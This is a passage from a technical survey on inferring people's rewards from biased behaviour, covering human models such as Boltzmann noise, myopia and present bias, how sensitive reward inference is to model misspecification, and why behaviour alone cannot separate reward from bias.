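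The observer sees the moves but not the memories, so it uses a particle filter inside another particle filter. The outer particles are values of θ, and each has inner particles that represent what the person might remember. For every new move, the observer simulates how the memories fade, works out what the person would then believe, and reweights the particles by how likely the move is given that belief. The outer weights approximate the posterior over θ, just as model weights approximate the posterior over the bias models in a library.

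An exact sum over all possible memories would soon become impossible, because their number grows very quickly with the length of the record. The particle method is fast enough to run as the person moves, but only because Zhu and colleagues trained a policy for each of 11 values of θ beforehand. If the reward were also unknown and had 64 candidates, they would need 704 policies.

After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.009. The test conditions were favourable, since the true θ was always one of the 11 values the observer considered and the observer had the right model of forgetting. Even so, the estimate took time to settle. In one run with a true value of 0.4, it wavered between 0.4 and 0.6 because both values led to similar behaviour.

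### Competing explanations of human behaviour

These results show little about whether an observer can tell several biases apart in real people. Brooks and Szafir's study of people steering past a virtual robot comes closer to testing this, because the observer has to infer which of four beliefs about the robot explains a person's movements. When the observer knew the person's goal, it picked the right belief 45 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. It mostly mistook one robot that was safe to pass closely for another, or confused the unpredictable robot with the one that gave chase.

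When Brooks and Szafir inferred the goal as well, allowing for all four beliefs did not clearly improve on treating the robot as a fixed obstacle. The goal became obvious as people approached it, so there may have been little room for improvement. The study is also a limited test of bias because the participants' beliefs, which differed between conditions, were correct. The experimenters had told them how the robot behaved.

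*Bias or Optimality?* (2025) compares two kinds of model of how people learn about payoffs: Bayesian learners and learners with a confirmation bias. It tests them on people's repeated choices between options with uncertain payoffs, and scores the models for each participant by BIC. Both kinds fitted the choices fairly well, and the paper suggests that a mixture of the two might describe people better. It does not study what people value.

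| System | Reward | Whose behaviour | What can vary besides noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | inferred from 3 to 20 goals | simulations, with a test on 5 people | extent of planning |
| Wei and colleagues | inferred | simulations | beliefs about actions |
| Bajgar and colleagues | inferred | simulations | nothing |
| *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* | given | simulations | attention |
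| Zhu and colleagues | given | simulations | memory |
| Brooks and Szafir | inferred from 3 goals | 102 people | beliefs about a robot |
| *Bias or Optimality?* | given | people | Bayesian or biased learning |

None of these systems compares a broad library of biases on human data while also inferring the reward. The models of road users and risk-averse drivers described earlier used human data, but each focused on one family of bias. Combining the existing systems would not be enough to fill this gap, because Wei and colleagues' method and the attention-aware one each return a single best estimate. Neither gives the marginal likelihood that the observer would need to weigh, for example, a false belief against a lapse of attention.

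## What a wrong or simplified human model costs

A library of bias models is worth the computation it requires only if modeling the bias correctly makes the inferred reward more accurate. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated people, whose true rewards they know. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter who asked real people for their rewards would have to trust the answers, which may also be biased.

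### What a biased person reveals

Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias in their scheme and gave the observer the correct planner, including the strength of the bias. The people acted in 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and updated its beliefs about 64 possible rewards.

The score was the log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward. Lower is better, and an observer who ignores the behaviour and assigns equal probability to each of 64 rewards scores 4.16.

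After 30 steps, every bias except the distorted values of prospect theory had at least one strength at which the observer did better than with a rational person, although the team had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimists with ω = 3.16 gave the best result. The team picked the best strength for each bias after seeing the scores, and many other strengths made inference worse. The experiment therefore shows that a bias can help, but it doesn't show that typical human biases do.

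A rational person's choices show only which option is better, while noisy choices also show by how much. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational film-watcher goes to bed early on 69 per cent of evenings if a film is worth 1, and on 86 per cent if it is worth nothing. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an observer can identify the reward completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but learn nothing about it from rational behaviour.

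That proof assumes a known β, so an observer who must also infer β loses some of this advantage.

Short-sightedness helped for a similar reason in a driving simulation. The driver wanted to merge between two cars, and the four possible rewards differed in how much the driver minded missing a target speed.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|---|
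| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.25 |

With a horizon of 7, all four kinds of driver merged in much the same way, so the observer ended with the same one-in-four probability for each kind that it started with. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake the car ahead, while the others merged.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

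Chan and colleagues then repeated the inference with an observer who assumed that every biased person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. The results were much worse, and using the wrong model affected them far more than which bias the person had. In some cases the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. This can happen because log loss heavily penalises misplaced confidence. An observer whose posterior gives the true reward a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a loss of 9.2, more than twice the 4.16 it would have from keeping its prior.

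In one small grid example, a person who plans four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The Boltzmann observer assumes that the person considered both rewards, and wrongly concludes that the nearby one is worth nearly as much as the larger one.

In many cases, an observer that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than the Boltzmann observer. So did one that mistook a short horizon for a low discount factor, or the reverse. This is encouraging for a library, which can include only a limited number of strengths for each bias.

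But the comparison used only one, fairly high β. A lower β, which corresponds to more frequent mistakes, would have made the Boltzmann observer less confident, so some of the loss may come from the wrong noise level rather than the missing bias.

### Fitting the noise level

The 2022 paper *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tests how much a better β can help. Simulated people moved around a grid of squares in four colours, and the observer considered 1,000 possible rewards for those colours. In a calibration phase, each person gave five demonstrations for each of four known rewards, and the observer chose the β that made those demonstrations most probable. It then used five more demonstrations to infer an unknown reward.

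The team compared fitting β with using a default of β = 1 and with an observer who knew the person's true planner. They scored each method by regret, which is 0 if acting on the inferred reward is as good as acting on the true one, and 1 if it is no better than acting at random. When the people were Boltzmann-rational, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it.

Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person makes a mistake that loses 0.8. Under the true reward, the probability of that choice is at most exp(−0.8β), which is 0.45 at β = 1, 0.02 at β = 5 and 0.0003 at β = 10. An observer that assumes a high β can therefore almost rule out the true reward after one mistake, while one that assumes a low β learns more slowly but still considers the true reward plausible. Underestimating β had little effect on regret, although it made the estimated reward values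 less accurate.

The team also tested three systematic biases. Fitting β reduced regret for myopic people and for people who care mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not for optimists. Even where it helped, regret often remained much higher than with the true planner.

The best result for fitted noise came from people who were both myopic and focused on the most intense moment:

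| Observer's model | Regret |
|---|---|
| default β = 1 | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| true planner | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

Fitting a single number closed about four fifths of the gap, and the remaining difference is within the margin of error. This is evidence against needing a library of bias models, but it comes from only one pair of biases at one strength.

Fitting β can also prevent mistakes by making the observer ignore the evidence. Suppose a person values a film at 1, discounts at γ = 0.4, and has β = 1. They watch films on 55 per cent of evenings. An observer who knows the film's value but assumes γ = 0.9 thinks the early night is better by 0.8, so its best fit is β = 0. It will then learn nothing from this person's later choices, whereas an observer with the right γ could learn a lot.

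A model can fit behaviour well and still lead to the wrong reward. For very myopic people (γ = 0.1), the Boltzmann model could match the behaviour closely, but the observer still did worse than with the true planner. This was because many rewards fitted the behaviour about equally well.

In a user study, seven people gave demonstrations for five assigned rewards using slippery controls. Fitting β on four of the rewards improved inference of the fifth. Fitting β made little difference for choices between two routes, which people made almost perfectly. The study did not test a model of the participants' actual biases.

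A more flexible noise model might account for more of a person's bias. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a β that varies from state to state, but gives only preliminary results. The method also needs several people who share a reward, because with one person it can't separate the reward from the varying β.

### Learning the planner from data

An observer could train a neural network to act as the planner instead of choosing one. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) used a network whose structure imitates repeated Bellman updates. They trained it to reproduce people's policies, then held it fixed and adjusted the reward until the network's output matched a new person's behaviour.

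The simulations included an optimal person, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic person, and two people who were overconfident and underconfident, respectively, about the most likely outcome of an action. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in all. The observer had 8,000 demonstrated policies on different grids for each of the twelve.

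In one version of the method, the observer had the rewards for 7,000 of these grids and inferred them for the other 1,000. In the other, it had none of the rewards. The team first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

The score was the percentage of the available reward that the observer could obtain by planning with the inferred reward.

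| Observer's planner | Six people without noise | Six people with noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact, nearly optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| network trained on optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| network trained on Boltzmann behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| network trained on the person, with known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| network trained on the person, without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |

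When all four methods used a network, the two that learned the planner beat the two that assumed a fixed one. Shah and colleagues still conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner outweighs the benefit of learning. This is true for people who act without noise, but the exact planner did far worse on noisy people because it assumed they make almost no mistakes. They did not test an exact planner with the right noise level or the right bias on noisy people, which would be closer to what a library of bias models offers.

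Bias by itself did little damage in this task. The exact planner did not model bias but still obtained 96 to 97 per cent of the reward with the two noiseless discounters. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality can work here because, if a person eventually reaches the best square, the observer only has to identify that square and go there. Bias mattered more when combined with noise. For noisy naive discounters, learning the planner with known rewards scored 98.5 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the network trained on Boltzmann behaviour.

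The version without known rewards depended on starting from an optimal planner. Without that start, joint training obtained only 2.6 per cent of the reward, yet it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal person's actions on new grids, compared with 64 per cent when it started from the optimal planner. The exact planner predicted only 26 per cent, partly because several actions are often equally good, but it recovered 98 per cent of the reward. A designer therefore can't choose between human models on predictive accuracy alone.

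These results are from 2019, and Shah and colleagues expect better networks to reduce the loss from approximate planning. The method would still need thousands of demonstrations from a person who plans the same way every time.

### When a small error in the model matters

Even a good human model will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much this error affects the inferred reward. They measure the error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted action probabilities, and they infer the single reward that best fits the behaviour.

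They first prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers are rewarding. People with θ near 0 prefer low numbers, but they also overvalue a tiny range around one high number by a factor of a billion. If such a person's only recorded choice is that number, an observer who doesn't know about this quirk infers that θ is near 1.

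The model counts as nearly right only if the range is extremely narrow. If the range is a trillionth wide, the person picks a number inside it less than once in a thousand choices. Hong and colleagues consider the worst case unlikely in practice because it requires an odd bias exactly where the observer happens to look.

Their second theorem gives a limit on the average error:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

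The average is over the states the person visits. The theorem assumes that one reward fits best and that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameter changes (strong log-concavity). Roughly, an action that becomes less likely as the reward parameter rises must not become more likely again as it rises further.

For example, suppose the film-watcher values a film at 1 and discounts at γ = 0.8, but the observer assumes γ = 0.9. Both use β = 1. The person goes to bed early on 65 per cent of evenings, but the observer would have expected 69 per cent. The observer explains the difference by inferring that a film is worth 1.2, a squared error of 0.04. The divergence is about 0.0045. If a film could be worth anything from 0 to 2, c is 0.12 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 0.07.

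The guarantee weakens if people are very consistent. If one option could be better than the other by as much as 4, a person would choose it 98 per cent of the time, and c would be at most 0.018. The limit would then be more than 100 times the divergence, because a small change in such a high percentage can reflect a large change in reward.

Hong and colleagues also limit the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. With k actions and a maximum reward of R_max, it is at most

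2 × k × R_max × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*))

where γ* is the person's discount factor and γ is the observer's. In the film example this gives 60, while the actual divergence is 0.0045. The formula shows that a smaller mistake about γ has a smaller maximum effect, but it says little about the size of the effect.

The condition can also fail in simple problems. Hong and colleagues describe a person on a 3 × 3 grid for whom going up is best when a reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

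In experiments on three grids and a spacecraft-landing game, larger errors in the human model generally led to larger errors in the inferred reward, with no sudden jumps. The grid experiments tested overconfidence and myopia. In the game, the simulated players misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. The observer had to infer only one number in each case, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad.

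They also collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The team trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated its policy as the true human one. The reward error fell steadily as they mixed more of this policy into the observer's near-optimal model, but each step brought that model closer to the policy treated as true. A designer who adds a plausible but wrong bias to a library may not be bringing the model closer to the truth.

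### Which errors a model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the human model don't invalidate the inferred reward when the observer has unlimited data. They first define which changes to a reward are harmless. A model is then robust to a person's real planner exactly when, for every reward, the planner behaves as the model would under a harmlessly changed version of that reward.

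Whether an error in the human model is harmless depends on what the inferred reward has to get right. If it only has to recommend the same best policies, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in many ways without harm. It works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and whose most likely actions in each state are exactly the best ones, even if the probabilities don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A smoker who would rather abstain doesn't meet the second condition, because smoking is their most likely action but not the best one by their own preferences.

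If the inferred reward must also rank all other policies correctly, the Boltzmann model is robust to little beyond a wrong β. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result, in a longer treatment from November 2024, for the variant in which people value randomness for its own sake. A model that assumes perfect optimality is not robust to any errors under this stricter standard, and none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

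These verdicts are strict, because a model fails if even one reward misleads the observer. If the film-watcher's γ is 0.90 and the observer assumes 0.91, the observer overestimates a film's value by 0.02 and gives bad advice only to people who value a film between 1.78 and 1.80. The model still counts as intolerant of the error.

Skalse and Abate later measure the size of the error in the inferred reward instead, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They use a distance between rewards that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the human model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

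Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion than Hong and colleagues, and the two teams measure different things. Skalse and Abate object that the ordinary numerical distance between rewards is misleading. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes it greatly without changing which policies are better, while changing 0.01 to −0.01 is a tiny change that can reverse every preference. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that one reward fits best, which is usually false, and for relying on log-concavity.

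The distance between policy rankings doesn't account for how much is at stake, which is a drawback when judging practical harm. Suppose a person values a film at 1.79, but an observer with a slightly wrong γ infers 1.81. This reverses the ranking of policies, so the distance is 1, the largest possible. But if the person followed the resulting advice and watched a film every evening, the total value of their future would fall only from 20 to 19.9.

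### Four strategies compared

| Strategy | What the observer needs | Evidence on biased people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| one fixed model | a planner and a noise level | sometimes worse than the prior | confident mistakes |
| fitted noise | tasks with known rewards, or a prior on β | regret of 0.11, against 0.05 with the true planner, for one pair of biases | may ignore informative behaviour |
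| learned planner | thousands of demonstrations, with known rewards or a near-optimal start | 86 to 90 per cent of the available reward, averaged over twelve simulated people | approximate planning |
| library | a list of biases and a prior over them | not tested in these studies | the true planner may be missing |

The figures come from different tasks and use different scores, so we can't use them to rank the strategies. Researchers have compared a fixed model with the true bias model, with fitted noise, and with a learned planner within single studies. None of these studies compares fitted noise with a learned planner, or tests a library where the observer must infer which bias a person has. Results for observers who already know the true planner indicate the best a library could do.

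If the true planner is in the library, not knowing which one it is adds at most the entropy of the prior over planners to the observer's log loss, on average over people drawn from the observer's prior. An observer with a single wrong model has no such limit. For five equally likely planners, the limit is ln 5, or about 1.6. For a hundred it is about 4.6, which is more than the 4.16 that an observer in Chan and colleagues' test would score by ignoring the behaviour, so the limit no longer guarantees that the library is useful. The actual extra loss shrinks as the behaviour reveals the person's planner.

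A fair test would give all four strategies the same demonstrations from people whose bias the observer doesn't know, and score them the same way. It should include an exact Boltzmann planner with a fitted β, the simplest serious alternative to a library. Tests on real people would be harder to design. In the experiments with seven and ten participants, the experimenters or the game set the goal, so the results do not show how well any of the strategies recovers what people want for themselves.

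## Why behaviour alone cannot separate reward from bias

When real people choose for themselves, the observer sees only their behaviour and has no known reward to check its answer against. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what the observer could learn from an unlimited record of that behaviour. Their observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy, so it can already predict every action and would learn nothing from watching longer. They call a planner and reward compatible with the policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy.

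### Any reward fits any behaviour

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. The definition of a planner allows a function that ignores its input.

Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that can produce the observed policy π from some reward is consistent with the behaviour.

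Suppose the film-watcher goes to bed early every night. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs that fit this policy, or any other, perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| indifferent: returns the observed policy for every reward | 0 everywhere | has no preferences and acts out of habit |
| greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | wants to do exactly what they do, and never errs |
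| anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | dislikes everything they do, and always errs |

Negating both parts of the greedy pair gives the anti-greedy one. The same trick works on any pair. Define −p as the planner that treats a reward R as p would treat −R:

−p(R) = p(−R)

Then −p(−R) = p(R), because the two minus signs cancel. So if a smoker values health but gives in to temptation, an equally accurate explanation of their behaviour is that they value illness and plan to avoid it, with the same lapses.

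Nobody would accept these as accounts of a person, but the behaviour provides no evidence against them, and a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude them either. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of Hume's point that facts never settle what ought to be the case without some further assumption.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

An observer that can't identify the reward could instead look for a policy that is reasonably good for every candidate reward. A theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, limits how well this can work. They studied an agent that sees its rewards through a faulty channel and doesn't know what the fault is. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer that sees a person's wants through an unknown planner.

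Regret is the value of the best policy for the true reward minus the value of the policy the observer chose. The theorem states that, for every policy, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward.

The proof pairs each reward R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with its mirror image 1 − R. If a policy earns a total of G over t steps under R, it earns t − G under the mirror image. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn under R. Then

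regret under R = M − G

regret under 1 − R = (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, the most any policy could lose under R, so at least one of them is at least (M − m)/2. The theorem follows by applying this to the reward with the largest M − m.

For example, suppose an assistant plans ten evenings for someone who gets either 1 from each early night and 0 from each film, or the reverse. If it plans seven early nights and three films, it loses 3 in the first case and 7 in the second. Planning five of each gives the smallest worst-case loss, which is 5. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which the best an agent can do is alternate between them and lose half of the attainable value.

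A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for the NeurIPS conference objected that adapting the theorem from corrupted rewards took little work. The theorem also describes the worst case, and an observer that gives the mirror-image reward a probability of one in a million expects to lose very little by ignoring it. But the theorem shows that such a low probability has to come from the observer's prior.

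### Why more environments do not help

Amin and Singh showed that when a person is rational, observing them in new environments can separate rewards that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this can fail when the planner, which maps rewards to behaviour, is unknown.

One reason is that a planner need not treat different environments consistently. The observer can regard all the environments as parts of one large environment whose state records where the person is. The person's behaviour across them is then a single policy, so the theorem still applies. An indifferent planner can store what the person does in each environment.

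Requiring the planner to follow the same principle in every environment, with a fixed reward, eliminates some explanations. If noisy neighbours make early nights useless and the person switches to films, a greedy planner with a fixed reward for early nights makes the wrong prediction. But the negated pair still fits, because −p with −R produces the same behaviour as p with R in every environment. Someone who wants to be tired but skilfully plans to avoid it will respond to the neighbours in the same way as someone who skilfully plans to be rested.

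To reject this explanation, the observer has to assume that people generally try to get what they want rather than its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour could establish it. They add that people often agree about one another's irrationality, and from this they infer that people must already share some normative assumptions.

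### What a library rules out

An observer with a library of bias models makes many such assumptions at once. The film example has two states and two actions, so there are four deterministic policies. A planner can assign any of the four to each reward, so if the observer considers 64 rewards, there are 4⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible planners, of which a library might contain a thousand. The theorem guarantees that some planner connects a given reward to the behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect that planner to be in the library.

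A library that requires β to be positive rules out Boltzmann choosers who favour worse actions, and so excludes the negated version of the standard model. It also has no planner that stores an arbitrary policy. These exclusions are a real reply to the theorem, and they explain how an observer could learn something about both the student's self-control and preference from a few evenings.

A library of bias models can still allow some degenerate pairs, or close variants of them. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 0 ignores the reward and picks actions uniformly at random, so it is an indifferent planner for that one policy. A noiseless model with a one-step planning horizon is the greedy planner. If the library includes that model and the observer allows any reward, every deterministic policy still has a greedy pair that produces it.

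### Impatience or a different reward

With noise, the greedy pair becomes a tie between two ordinary members of a library. Take a farsighted Boltzmann-rational person with action values Q(s, a). Now take a myopic person with the same β, who considers only the immediate reward, and set that reward to

R′(s, a) = Q(s, a)

Both choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), so they behave identically. In the film example, the myopic person gets an immediate reward of 20 from an early night and 19.2 from a film when rested, and 18 and 17.2 when tired. They go to bed early because they like it slightly better than a film, and they don't consider the next day.

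Economists encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which they use to study decisions with delayed consequences, such as when to buy a games console. Rust proved in 1994 that choices don't identify the discount factor in these models, and Magnac and Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Abbring and Daljord (2018) state in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that once the researcher fixes the reward for one option in every state, then for every discount factor from 0 up to 1, exactly one set of rewards for the remaining options fits the choices perfectly.

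Suppose the observer knows that being rested is worth 2 a day and that an early night has no other reward. It sees the person go to bed early on 69 per cent of evenings, and assumes β = 1. An early night must then be better than a film by 0.8, so

2γ − (value of a film) = 0.8

The first three columns of the table show some of the solutions. The last column shows what each person would do on an evening when noisy neighbours lower their chance of being rested after an early night from 1 to 0.5.

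| Discount factor γ | Value of a film | Early nights when quiet | Early nights when noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 69% | 60% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 69% | 48% |

On quiet evenings, the same behaviour fits someone who dislikes films and someone who likes them. The table also shows that restricting the reward can help tell them apart. If the observer knows that the person enjoys films, γ must be above 0.4. If the reward depends only on the current state and not on the action, a person with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either action and would choose each with equal probability, so any other behaviour rules out γ = 0.

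The other way is to change the environment. Noise from the neighbours affects how tomorrow will go but not how enjoyable tonight is, so only people who care about tomorrow respond to it. Economists call the assumption behind this comparison an exclusion restriction, because it excludes some variable from the immediate reward. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes the variable as one that affects expected future payoffs but not current ones. In a study of games consoles, for example, the variable was the expected quality of future releases.

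In the film example, the observer can recover γ from two kinds of evening only because it already knows the value of being rested. Without that knowledge, it can't distinguish a person with γ = 0.6 who values rest at 3 from a person with γ = 0.9 who values it at 2, because they behave the same way on both quiet and noisy evenings.

Abbring and Daljord prove that an exclusion restriction generally leaves several possible values of the discount factor γ, contrary to what many applied researchers had assumed. Changing γ also changes the inferred value of all later choices, so the equation for γ can have more than one solution. The number of solutions is finite if the researcher excludes values very close to 1. In some problems, such as deciding when to permanently stop doing something, the equation has only one solution.

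Assuming a particular mathematical form for the reward can also single out one discount factor. Abbring and Daljord warn that this depends on the assumed distribution of the random part of the choice. Without that assumption, every discount factor is possible again.

### Mistakes or changing tastes

These economic models also interpret randomness in choices differently. In the account used so far, a Boltzmann-rational person who watches a film on 31 per cent of evenings makes a mistake each time. Abbring and Daljord's model gives the same probabilities for a person who never makes mistakes. Each option's reward includes a random amount that the person knows and the researcher doesn't. On some evenings a film appeals more than usual, and the person is right to choose it.

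The two explanations predict the same choices in the film example but imply different advice. An assistant should encourage an early night every evening if watching films is a mistake, but leave the choice to the person if their tastes vary. The observer can choose between the explanations by assuming that tastes don't vary from day to day, or by finding something that predicts the variation. For instance, if the person watches films mainly when a favourite director has a new one out, changing tastes become the better explanation.

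### Present bias

Including time inconsistency in the library adds another parameter that can trade off against the reward. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting. A reward one period away is multiplied by bδ and a reward two periods away by bδ², where δ is an ordinary discount factor and b is an extra discount on all future rewards. A person is time-consistent if b = 1 and present-biased if b is below 1, and the paper assumes that present-biased people foresee their own future bias.

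Abbring and colleagues prove that any b and δ can fit any set of choice probabilities. The proof constructs the rewards by working backwards:

1. In the last period nothing lies ahead, so the log-odds of each choice give the difference in reward directly. The reward for one reference option is 0.
2. From these rewards and the choice probabilities, compute how much the person values arriving in each state of the last period.
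3. In the period before, the log-odds equal the difference in reward plus bδ times the difference in expected future value. Subtract the future part, and the rest is the difference in reward.
4. Repeat until the first period.

Each step has exactly one answer, whatever values of b and δ the researcher started with. So a time-consistent person with one set of rewards behaves exactly like a present-biased person with a different set.

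With two exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs (b, δ) remain. Even then, Abbring and colleagues find that limited data give a good estimate of the product bδ but poor estimates of b and δ separately. For example, b = 0.7 with δ = 0.95 and b = 0.75 with δ = 0.887 both reduce next period's rewards to 66.5 per cent of their value. The pairs differ slightly for later rewards, reducing those two periods away to 63 and 59 per cent respectively. A person with the first pair has a stronger bias, but a researcher would need a great deal of data to distinguish the two pairs.

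Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for preference reversals, or for people who pay to restrict their own later choices. They also report that Fang and Wang's 2015 study of mammogram decisions gave an incorrect proof that choices could identify partly naive present bias.

### When the observer knows the bias exactly

In these examples the observer doesn't know how heavily the person discounts. Skalse and Abate's paper on non-exponential discounting assumes the observer knows the person's exact discount function, their noise level, and whether they are naive or sophisticated. The reward is still ambiguous, and the ambiguity is more harmful for people who discount non-exponentially than for those who discount exponentially.

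For a Boltzmann-rational person with exponential discounting, the remaining ambiguity is potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged in the same environment. Skalse and Abate prove a corresponding result for naive and sophisticated people. Two rewards lead to the same behaviour exactly when the action values the person uses differ by an amount that depends only on the state:

Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

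But these action values include the person's own discounting. To advise someone on what would be best without the bias, an assistant has to recalculate the values with exponential discounting, and the two rewards can then lead to different advice.

Their gym example can illustrate this. The table adds an alternative reward that produces the same behaviour in a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1:

| Event | Original reward | Alternative reward |
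|---|---|---|
| stay away from the gym | 0 | 0 |
| join | −1 | 14 |
| exercise | −16 | −46 |
| go home after joining | 0 | −30 |
| enjoy the benefit | 30 | 30 |

The alternative reward function lowers the reward for both options inside the gym by 30, so the choice between them doesn't change. At the entrance, one step earlier, the agent discounts this loss to 15, which the alternative offsets by adding 15 to the reward for joining. A naive discounter joins and then goes home under either reward function, and a sophisticated one stays away under either.

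Now suppose an assistant uses a discount factor of 0.9 to work out what the person should do. Joining and exercising is worth 8.9 under the original reward and −3.1 under the alternative, while staying away is worth 0 under both. The assistant would recommend the gym under the original reward and advise against it under the alternative, and no record of this person's behaviour at the gym can show which is right.

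The example is typical. Skalse and Abate prove that for any true reward, in almost any environment that eventually ends, another reward would lead to the same behaviour but have different best policies under exponential discounting. The proof covers every discount factor except the one that matches the person's discounting over the first step, which is 0.5 for k = 1. The same problem arises for a person who counts rewards fully up to some horizon and ignores them afterwards.

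Restricting the reward can also help. If the observer knows that going home from the gym carries no penalty, it can reject the alternative. Economists routinely make this kind of assumption by setting the reward for one option to zero in every state. Abbring and colleagues note that such choice data can't refute the assumption, even though it affects some of the model's predictions about how people would respond to new circumstances.

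### Caution or diminishing value

Risk aversion produces another tie. A person with entropic risk aversion judges a gamble with an uncertain total reward X by

−(1/θ) × log E[exp(−θX)]

This is the guaranteed amount that they consider as good as the gamble. A second person is risk-neutral, but each further unit of X adds less to their reward:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−θx)) / θ

One person judges a gamble X by the average of u(X). That average and the other person's measure both rise whenever E[exp(−θX)] falls, so the two people rank all gambles in the same order. With θ = 0.5, for example, both consider a coin toss for 0 or 4 as good as a guaranteed 1.13.

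If the person's caution is a bias, an assistant meant to correct it should choose the coin toss over a guaranteed 1.5, because the toss is worth 2 on average. But if each extra unit really is worth less to the person, the assistant should take the 1.5.

The two people rank the options in the same order, but noise makes their choice rates differ slightly. With Boltzmann noise and β = 1, the cautious person would choose the guaranteed 1.5 about 59 per cent of the time and the other person about 55 per cent. An observer could use this difference to tell them apart only if it trusted the noise formula to be accurate to within a few percentage points.

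Changing the environment gives stronger evidence. Suppose there are two payments, each 0 or 4. In one arrangement, a single coin toss decides both, so the total is 0 or 8. In the other, one payment is 4 exactly when the other is 0, so the total is always 4. The risk-neutral person adds up u for the separate payments and gets 1.73 on average from either arrangement, so they have no preference. The cautious person considers the total and prefers the second arrangement, valuing it at 4 and the first at 1.35.

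This test also assumes that the reward for a payment doesn't depend on how much the person has already received. Without that assumption, a risk-neutral person can value the total in the same way as the cautious one, and their behaviour again can't distinguish them. If we knew that the reward was proportional to the payment, we could tell them apart without a new environment, because the curvature would have to come from the planner.

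### Care or strength of desire

Observing a person in more environments doesn't help separate β from the scale of the reward, because doubling every reward doubles every action value in every environment. Separating them requires restricting the reward, for example by defining the best possible outcome as worth 1.

Whether a person cares more or chooses more carefully does not affect advice to that person alone, but it matters when an assistant has to divide its time between two people. If one takes the better option 98 per cent of the time and the other 69 per cent, the first may care roughly five times as much, or be roughly five times as careful. Assuming that both are equally careful, or that both care equally, would settle which explanation holds, but the choices give no reason to prefer either assumption.

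### Beliefs and distorted experience

The neighbours' noise could reveal the film-watcher's discount factor only if the film-watcher knew about it. If the film-watcher goes to bed early just as often on noisy evenings, they may not care about tomorrow, or they may not know the neighbours are having a party. The econometrician Charles Manski made the general point that choices alone may not show whether a choice reflects how much a person values an outcome or how likely they think it is.

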